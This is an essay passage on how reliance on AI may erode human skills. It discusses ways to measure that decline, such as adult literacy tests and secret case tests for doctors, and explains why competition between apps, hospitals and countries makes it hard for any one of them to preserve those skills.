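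Regular testing of the wider population, as Critch and Krueger proposed in *ARCHES*, would show whether people's abilities are declining. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already tests adults' literacy and numeracy about once a decade. In its latest results, from 2022 and 2023, average literacy had improved significantly over the previous ten years only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or fallen in most other countries. Hardly anyone had used a chatbot for long by then, so these results are a useful baseline. They also give reason not to blame AI for every decline in the next round.

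A literacy test held once a decade is too infrequent, and it can't show whether doctors are losing their ability to diagnose. Each year, a government could instead ask a random sample of doctors, engineers and officials to work through standard cases without AI. It would need to keep the cases secret and similar in difficulty, and to pay people for their time. It should start soon, because once nearly everyone has relied on AI for years, nobody will be able to measure how good they were before.

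### Why it is hard to act alone

Competition discourages companies from protecting their customers' skills. Suppose two homework apps have 10 million students each. If one starts making students attempt a problem before it helps them, 3 million of its students switch to the other. If both do this, neither loses students to the other. Each company is better off giving answers right away whatever its rival does, even if both would like students to learn more. An agreement between the two might also fail, because students could move to a third app. Competition would undermine a cap on the accuracy of AI advice in the same way.

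Employers face a similar choice. A hospital that gives its doctors half a day a week to practise without AI needs about a tenth more doctor time to treat the same number of patients. If insurers pay every hospital the same amount per patient, this hospital falls behind financially, and other hospitals can hire the doctors it has trained.

Competition is less of an obstacle when the buyer wants the skill. Parents and schools may choose an app because it makes children think, as long as they can find out which apps do. Airlines accept the cost of simulator training partly because a crash could ruin them, and partly because their competitors have to follow the same rules. Medical boards could apply one rule to all the doctors they license, and patients can't easily go abroad to avoid it.

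Software companies sell to the whole world, so a national rule would put them at more of a disadvantage. A country that slowed its AI developers might also worry about another overtaking it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also praise competition for driving progress and acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Even if AI companies agreed on such limits, people could still lose their skills by relying on the AI the limits allowed. For example, a hospital can become dependent on a system only slightly better than its doctors.
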